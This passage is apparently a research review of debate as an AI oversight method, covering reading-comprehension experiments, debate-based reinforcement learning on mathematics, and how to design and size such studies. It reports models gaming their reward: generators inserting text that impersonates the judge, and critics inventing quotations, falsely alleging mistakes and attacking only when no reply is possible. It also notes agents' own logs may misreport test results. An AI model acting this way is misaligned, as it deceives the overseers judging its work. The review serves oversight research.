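Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from letting the judge hear a case for each answer. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68 percent of the time with one consultant and 77 percent with debate. Accuracy was 72 percent when the researchers ran a separate consultancy for each answer and averaged the judge's verdicts, and 75 percent when they showed the judge both consultants' speeches together. The debaters' replies to each other therefore account for at most two points of debate's nine-point lead.

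The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before training. The consultants quoted less, and almost all the quotations in their second speeches repeated those in their first. As in the other hidden-passage experiments, much of the benefit may be that the judge saw more of the story. But the debaters' methods also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained with. The correlation between success with the training judge and success with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which had apparently learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the training judge.

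In a more recent experiment on *QuALITY*, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with one to eight billion parameters to play the prover and estimator in the 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The models failed to learn the game. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and the prover hardly changed. In a published example from a larger model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can teach. Their models may also have been too weak to divide a claim sensibly, in which case the experiment is little evidence of how the protocol would work with capable ones.

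Both Radhakrishnan and Arnesen et al. assigned each debater an answer to defend. A model that must defend the wrong answer half of the time can learn to argue better, but these experiments can't show whether it would learn to choose better answers, which is the purpose of training by debate.

### Training a model to solve mathematics problems

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported training runs in which the model chose its own answers. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), uses "reward hacking" for what this report calls judge exploitation.

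One copy of the model, the generator, writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges eight times whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of these votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest, so if the generator wins six votes to two, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updates the model that plays both roles, while the judge stays frozen. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

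The team compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge rewarded the generator without input from a critic. In the other, the generator received rewards for matching the answer key, which gives an approximate upper limit on performance.

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critic's argument | 74.7% |
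| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate's share of the gap is

performance gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45.

This figure measures how often the generator was right, not how often the judge was, so it can't be compared with the gaps recovered on *QuALITY*. It is also imprecise because the ceiling comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the figure would have been 37 or 57 percent. The team gives a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak was higher than the peak without a critic, but acknowledges that this probability is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

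The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the generator's accuracy declined while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is safer than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

### The judge's reliability during training

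To measure the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the corresponding numbers for incorrect solutions. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 incorrect ones. The judge's coefficient is 0.73. If the generator then learns to make incorrect solutions look convincing, the judge might accept 74 correct solutions and 20 incorrect ones. The generator's reward would rise from 0.75 to 0.94 while the coefficient fell to 0.34.

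Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily during training. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, the generator did not learn to impersonate the judge or critic, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

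Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The team set the learning rate four times lower in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. Debate therefore took longer to reach its peak, and exploitation may also have taken longer to develop.

The team also tried two remedies without a critic, and neither worked. One asked the generator to write its solution in short numbered steps. The other showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and asked it to pick the better one, but the generator then learned to exploit the judge faster. In the experiments on stories, showing the judge two consultants' speeches together had given most of the benefit of debate. Those consultants defended different answers, though, while two solutions to a mathematics problem can contain the same mistake.

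### Why critics needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, the critics' arguments grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticisms. According to the team's post about the paper, the generator's accuracy collapsed. The team then reduced the critics' reward if they exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Training was stable with all three limits.

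The critic has an advantage because it writes second. It can look for whatever seems weakest in a finished solution, while the generator has to prepare for any possible attack. The critic's reward also gives it no incentive to say that a solution is correct. The team's usual instructions told critics to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. By the end of training they rarely did, and they behaved the same way as critics told to attack.

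Even with the 150-word limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems, though they also found real gaps in the reasoning. The team tolerates the bad behaviour because only the generator's first answer matters after training, and compares the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The team thinks current models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

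A critic can also fail to persuade the judge of something true. In a separate experiment, the team used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify the solutions itself. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from them. One condition for success with untrained models was that the critic had more knowledge than the judge. During training, that isn't enough if the judge doesn't respond to good criticism.

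### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The generator learned to exploit this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the generator answer the critic slowed it further. With both a critique and a rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone.

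The transcripts from these runs are more troubling than the scores. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal. With the normal judge, rebuttals gave no advantage. Both results fit the idea that rebuttals help mainly when false objections are persuading the judge.

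Rebuttals may not suit every task. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, which imitated training by selecting among drafts, a rebuttal raised the proposer's accuracy on code and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. In the same post, a fixed critic did about as well as one that improved. However, in the Google DeepMind team's preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the generator were no better than no critic. The post's main comparison covered only 28 questions and could easily have missed a small benefit from improving the critic, so whether critics need training remains open.

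### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on the harder problems from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. The generator and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. As in the Google DeepMind runs, generators trained with a critic were more accurate than those trained without one but less accurate than those trained on the answer key.

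In the longer of two debate formats, however, the judge's agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and then attack it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

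A likely reason the generator still improved is that training compared each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. A judge that accepts 10 percent of correct solutions and 2 percent of incorrect ones rejects most correct solutions, but they still get more reward than average. The generator stops learning to be right only when the judge no longer favors correct solutions or when other features affect the reward more than correctness does.

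Wells and colleagues present the result as preliminary. The plotted runs use one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. When they replaced the judge with a copy of Qwen3-30B, all the training methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already classify the solutions almost perfectly.

The Google DeepMind team attributes the difference between the two studies mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little left to learn in either role. The team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words), which artificially weakened it. The Google DeepMind runs used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of their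 parameters.

Easy problems could well encourage a critic to mislead. If a generator solves 95 of 100 problems, a critic rewarded only for rejections has a real error to report in five cases and can win the other 95 only by deceiving the judge. But easy problems can't be the whole explanation, because the Google DeepMind critics also exploited the judge on hard problems until the team limited how much they could write. Critics in the other study could write several times as much, and in the longer format they also had the last word. Wells and colleagues themselves blame the critic's last word and its lack of any reason to be honest. Running both sets of problems with and without a strict word limit would show how much difficulty and length each contribute.

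### What a training task needs

Researchers can check whether a task leaves room for improvement by first training a model with the correct answers as its reward. Wang did this with both small models. The larger gained 5.4 points, but the smaller showed no clear gain, so a debate experiment with it could have failed for reasons unrelated to debate. The critic also needs room to improve, so the generator must make enough mistakes to make learning to find them worthwhile.

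The critic must also be able to explain those mistakes in about 100 words. That is enough to point out a wrong sum or a skipped case, which the judge can check against the solution. On a story, a critic could include one decisive quotation, but probably couldn't fairly describe several scenes that support different conclusions.

Researchers should use the answer key only to measure accuracy. If it shapes the rewards, the experiment no longer represents a task on which nobody has the answers. Without the key, researchers would see the reward rise and could easily mistake exploitation of the judge for progress. They also need to measure accuracy on new problems, because tricks that work on one problem transfer easily to others. When the Google DeepMind team trained on a fifth of its data, exploitation developed faster. The team suggests that a judge makes similar errors on many problems, whereas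 mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

Neither set of mathematics runs used human judges. A person might ignore the capital letters that swayed a small model, or might tire of checking objections and start to trust whoever sounds more certain. The runs also did not test whether the results transfer to disputes over textual evidence. The judge had the entire problem and solution, so it could catch an invented arithmetic error by redoing the calculation, but it could not use that method to decide whether a character's modest remark outweighs a boast.

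## Choosing a task on which to test debate

Several experiments described so far used tasks on which debate was unlikely to help, or comparisons that could not show why it helped. Researchers often learned this only from the results. A pilot with a few dozen questions would have exposed most of these problems at a fraction of the cost.

### What to check in a pilot

The pilot should first measure how much judges could gain, by comparing judges who get no help with judges who know everything the debaters know. If the first group already gets 85 percent right and the second 90 percent, a debate that closed half the gap would add 2.5 percentage points, which few experiments could detect. When the task has no text to hide, the informed group has to be people who already have the knowledge, such as programmers on a coding task.

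The task must also be one where someone can argue well for the wrong answer. Consultancy is a convenient way to test this, because a dishonest consultant has no opponent. If dishonest consultants seldom win even then, the judge doesn't need an opponent to expose them. In the 2023 experiments, human consultants defending wrong answers convinced 40 percent of their judges, but GPT-4 convinced only 13 percent. The code pilots ended largely because the models argued poorly for wrong outputs.

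Telling a model to deceive does not make it good at deceiving. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong final answers. Early in training, it made obvious leaps in logic and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because correct solutions earned more reward.

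*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes another way to find a real dispute. Two expert models answer each question independently, and the researchers keep only the questions on which the models disagree. Each model then defends its own answer. But models also disagree when a question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong, so this method probably selects faulty questions as well as hard ones. Both models may also be wrong, leaving neither to argue for the correct answer.

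Next, the experimenter has to control what the judge can learn outside the arguments. Hiding a story does little good if the judge can find it online. Judges can pick up clues that have nothing to do with the evidence. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so their software showed neither speech until both were ready. Differences in style can also reveal the dishonest debater if the two sides work from different instructions.

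The questions must have settled answers, and the experimenter should estimate how many answers in the key are wrong or arguable. Michael and colleagues derived their accuracy ceiling of 92.5 percent from ratings by debaters, who called about 10 percent of the answers arguable and 3 percent more likely wrong than right. A perfect judge who matches the key half the time on arguable questions and never on those where the key is wrong would score about 92 percent. Finding enough questions with reliable answers can be difficult. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* surveyed the available tests and found that most were either too easy for current models or had too many errors in their answer keys.

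The pilot should also include the comparison between a critic and an unaided judge that the same researchers recommend. A debater who has read a story the judge can't see should pass easily, but the result is hard to predict for code or mathematics.

If the judge is a model, it may already know the source. Michael and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had probably seen the Project Gutenberg stories in training. That did no harm while GPT-4 was only debating, since debaters are supposed to know the story, but a judge isn't. Giving the model only the question and the two answers shows whether it can do better than guessing without the source. About 194 questions are enough to tell 60 percent accuracy from guessing, at the standard of certainty used in the calculations below. A score above 50 percent could also come from clues in the wording, so it helps to have people who haven't read the source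 answer the same questions. If they score 50 percent and the model scores 70, memory is a likelier explanation than clues in the wording.

Finally, the study needs a baseline that a supervisor might choose in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone overseeing a deployed AI system is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This is a form of consultancy, and because the model has usually chosen the answer itself, it is open consultancy. The human experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025) therefore start from open consultancy and measure the effect of adding an intervention.

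Judges can score well in open consultancy just by agreeing with a model that is usually right. A reply to Roger's *Open consultancy* suggests giving judges of debates the same advantage by telling them which answer the model rates as more likely to win. To test whether the arguments add anything to the evidence, it is better to compare debate with giving judges the extracts alone.

### A pilot with invented numbers

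Suppose a team wants to test debate on aircraft accident reports of about 40,000 words each. The team writes 50 questions with two answers each and collects one judgment per question for each check.

| Check | Result | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 27 of 50 right (54%) | Continues |
| People with a day to read the report | 46 of 50 right (92%) | Continues, with 38 points to gain |
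| Dishonest consultants | 6 of 50 judges convinced (12%) | Writes more plausible wrong answers |
| Dishonest consultants, new wrong answers | 19 of 50 judges convinced (38%) | Continues, after measuring unaided accuracy again |
| Access to the source | Two judges found a report online | Switches to unpublished reports |
| Answer key | Careful readers dispute 4 of 50 answers | Drops the four and has the rest checked again |
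| Debater model alone, with the report | 47 of 50 right (94%) | Continues |
| Model judge, question and answers only | 36 of 50 right (72%) | Uses people, or tests the model again on the unpublished reports |

Results from a pilot of 50 judgments can be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to tell 54 percent from 92 percent, or to notice that lies almost never work, but far too imprecise to show whether debate beats consultancy. If a team picks its task because debate happened to do well in the pilot, debate will probably do less well in the full study.

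### How many judgments a study needs

The usual approximation for the number of independent judgments in each of two groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies that the study should be able to tell apart. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The 0.84 is for 80 percent power, which means a four in five chance of a significant result if the difference is real.

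The 2023 accuracies of 84 percent for human debate and 74 percent for human consultancy give

7.85 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.1² ≈ 257 judgments per group.

Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. With samples of that size, a true difference of ten points would reach significance only about half the time.

In the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, under the weaker incentive to abstain, judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with snippets and 72.8 percent when they also had arguments. Telling those apart takes

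7.85 × (0.1885 + 0.1980) / 0.02² ≈ 7,600 judgments per group.

A difference one fifth as large needs 25 times as many judgments, and accuracies closer to 50 percent raise the number slightly more. Few teams could pay for that many, and most wouldn't need to, because a supervisor would be unlikely to choose or reject debate over two percentage points. It makes more sense to decide in advance what difference would matter and collect enough judgments to detect it.

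A conventional "medium" effect may be larger than any plausible benefit from debate. Before recruiting, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people across five conditions to detect a medium effect. For two equal groups with accuracy near 50 percent, a medium effect is a gap of about 25 percentage points. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a smaller gap, with accuracy of 57.6 percent after debate and 48.8 percent after consultancy. Detecting that difference would take about 490 people in each group, and the groups had 92 and 80.

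Errors in the answer key also increase the number of judgments a study needs. If 5 percent of the official answers are wrong, judges whose true accuracies are 84 and 74 percent will appear to score 80.6 and 71.6 percent. The gap shrinks from ten points to nine, and the study needs 349 judgments per group instead of 257.

### When judges and passages repeat

These calculations assume that every judgment is independent, but in most debate studies the same people judge many times and several questions come from the same passage. Michael and colleagues acknowledge both, and they also held more than one debate on some questions. Twenty verdicts from one unusually careful judge are weaker evidence about debate than single verdicts from 20 people, because they depend heavily on that judge's skill.

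Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between judges. If each judge makes *m* judgments in a condition, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many judgments as it would if they were independent. A modest ρ of 0.05 means that, when average accuracy is 80 percent, judges' true accuracies typically differ from the average by about nine points. Even then, with 20 judgments per judge, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the required number from 257 to 501. If each passage also supplies five judgments per condition, and judgments on the same passage have the same correlation, the total is about 553.

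Adding more debates cannot make up for having too few judges. If ρ is 0.05, 12 judges in a condition provide at most as much information as 12 / 0.05 = 240 independent judgments, however many debates each judge reads. That is fewer than the 257 needed to detect a ten-point difference. Having too few passages limits the information in the same way.

Carro and colleagues used each judge only once, which avoids correlated judgments from the same person but rules out long training and makes every judgment expensive. Alternatively, every judge can work in every condition, on different stories, with every story used in every condition. A careful judge then raises the scores for both debate and consultancy, and most of that effect cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. They still have to allow for some people gaining more from debate than others. One way is to recalculate the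 result many times, randomly sampling judges and stories rather than individual judgments, to see how much the result depends on a few judges or stories.

### Measurable tasks and the tasks that need oversight

Most of these checks require an answer key, but someone who has the answers doesn't need debate to find them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, uses mathematics because the answers can be scored, and acknowledges that a developer with an answer key would simply train on it. The paper lists summarising long documents, open-ended research, and choices between competing values among the tasks most in need of oversight. It is much harder to tell whether debate has worked on those tasks.

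The usual reply is that tasks with known answers let researchers check the method, just as boiling water can be used to check a thermometer because its temperature is known. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic problems for this reason. They wanted tasks on which weak judges often fail but researchers can still tell who was right. Michael makes a similar case for sandwiching. If a procedure raises non-experts to the level of experts, that is some evidence that it could help experts with questions beyond their ability.

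The reply is reasonable but incomplete, and the alternative is to use debate without ever testing it. A thermometer that is right at two temperatures is probably right between them because the liquid inside expands steadily, but nobody knows of a similar regularity that connects programming contests to research plans. Both the Google DeepMind team and Elasky and colleagues say they have not tested whether their results transfer.

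An answer key can also change the judge's job. In the mathematics runs, only the final answer counted, so a judge who found a flaw in the reasoning still had to work out the right answer. The Google DeepMind team thinks this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, so the experiment may understate what debate can do. But a plausible, bad argument about values may be harder to detect than a bad calculation, so results from mathematics may overstate how well debate works on questions about values.

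Judges in the 2023 experiments had to choose the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, so when a question was ambiguous, they tried to guess what the writer had meant. Michael and colleagues point out that a person using an AI system would instead interpret an ambiguous question according to their own purposes, which the debaters would have to know or ask about. A debater could then try to win by persuading the judge to read the question in a way that favors their answer. Researchers have little chance to study this tactic when the answer key is fixed.

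Using tasks whose answers are slow or expensive to obtain would partly solve this problem. For example, people could judge debates about research proposals, and a panel of specialists could then spend weeks deciding which objections to the same proposals were sound. If debate kept helping judges as the answers became less exact, there would be more reason to trust it where no answers exist. But specialists' verdicts are less consistent than the results of program tests, so these studies would have more label errors and need more judgments.

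### What a hidden passage stands for

Debate has worked best with human judges on reading tasks where the passage is hidden from the judge, so it matters what kind of supervision these tasks resemble. Kenton and colleagues describe the judges in these tasks as artificially limited. They expect very capable systems to surpass people in areas including mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and hiding a story reproduces none of these gaps. The judge could also remove the disadvantage by reading the story.

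Reading everything becomes impractical when the text is long. At 250 words a minute, a 6,000-word story takes 24 minutes and a million-word record takes about 67 hours. The Google DeepMind team includes the records of coding agents, systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps, among the material that needs oversight. A programmer checking what such an agent did overnight might understand any line of the record but not have time to read them all. Like the judge in a hidden-passage experiment, the programmer hasn't read the whole text and needs someone to point out the lines that matter.

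Records differ from stories in ways that could make debate less reliable. Both debaters can know a short story thoroughly, so if neither quotes a line about bounty hunters, the line probably doesn't exist. In a million-word record, an honest debater might have missed a relevant line. Quotations from a record are also weaker evidence. What a narrator reports is usually true within the story, but an agent's record includes the agent's own account of its work. A verified quotation of "all tests passed" shows only that the agent wrote those words. Only entries written by independent software would confirm that the tests passed. Stories have a milder version of this problem when the evidence is something a character says, as with the alien ship's assurance about its masters.

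On balance, hidden-passage reading is a reasonable test of whether debate can help people supervise using selected evidence, but a poor test of whether it can help them follow reasoning they couldn't do themselves. Supervisors face both problems, so the results still have some value, though the objection limits what they apply to. Experimenters could bring the test closer to real records by using much longer texts and including sources that are sometimes false.

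### A better reading study

The existing reading experiments don't settle whether debaters' arguments help a judge who already has their quotations, or whether the answer depends on the kind of question. One study could address both by testing two kinds of question, each under the same three conditions, with the passage always hidden from the judge.

Before any debates take place, two people who have read each story would independently sort its questions by whether a single extract of up to 250 characters rules out one of the answers. The study would drop any question on which they disagreed. *QuALITY*'s ratings of how much text a question requires would help to find candidate questions, including those that need only one or two sentences, which Michael and colleagues left out. Sorting by how often judges succeed would be simpler, but the categories would then depend on the outcome being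 measured.

In the debate condition, judges would read a finished three-round debate between two models, with quotations verified by software. In the extracts-only condition, they would see the same quotations without the arguments, so any difference between these two conditions must come from the arguments. In the consultancy condition, judges would read a finished consultancy in which the consultant has the usual double space per round. The researchers could also estimate the results of open consultancy from the same sessions, as Kenton and colleagues did.

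The study would have to be large, because its main question is whether debate's lead over extracts differs between the two kinds of question. Answering it means subtracting one uncertain difference from another, which takes about twice as many judgments per group as estimating a single difference. Detecting a ten-point contrast at accuracies like those of 2023 would take 513 judgments per group. With 129 stories, one question of each kind per story, and four judges for each question in each condition, every group would have 516 judgments, for a total of 3,096. If each judge handled 30 stories, five in each of the six groups, the study would need about 103 people. The correlation between judgments might raise that number, and a pilot would show by how much.

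| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Extracts do as well as debate on both kinds of question, and both beat consultancy | Opponents help by choosing evidence. Supervisors could leave out the arguments, and reading experiments would reveal little about debates over reasoning. |
| Debate beats extracts only when one quotation settles the question | Arguments help judges see which quotation is decisive, as the theory of narrowing a dispute predicts. |
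| Debate beats extracts only on questions of interpretation | Arguments help people weigh evidence, which no theorem guarantees. This would be a good reason to try debate on less exact tasks. |
| Debate beats extracts when one quotation settles the question, but does worse on interpretation | Benefits and harms can cancel in an average, which might explain the results of 2022. |
| Debate beats extracts by about as much on both kinds | Arguments help, but the kind of question does not explain why earlier studies disagreed. |
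| Debate does no better than consultancy on questions of interpretation | An opponent gives judges little protection there, and supervisors should not rely on debate for such questions. |

The last result concerns a different comparison, so it could occur together with some of the others. "As well as" needs to be defined before the study begins. With 516 judgments per group, the margin of error on the difference between debate and extracts would be about five points for each kind of question, so the study could rule out a large benefit from the arguments but not a small one.

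The first result seems the most likely, given the 2022 studies and the fact that GPT-4-Turbo judged better when it was given only quotations. But neither the 2022 studies nor the GPT-4-Turbo result tested people who could not see the passage.
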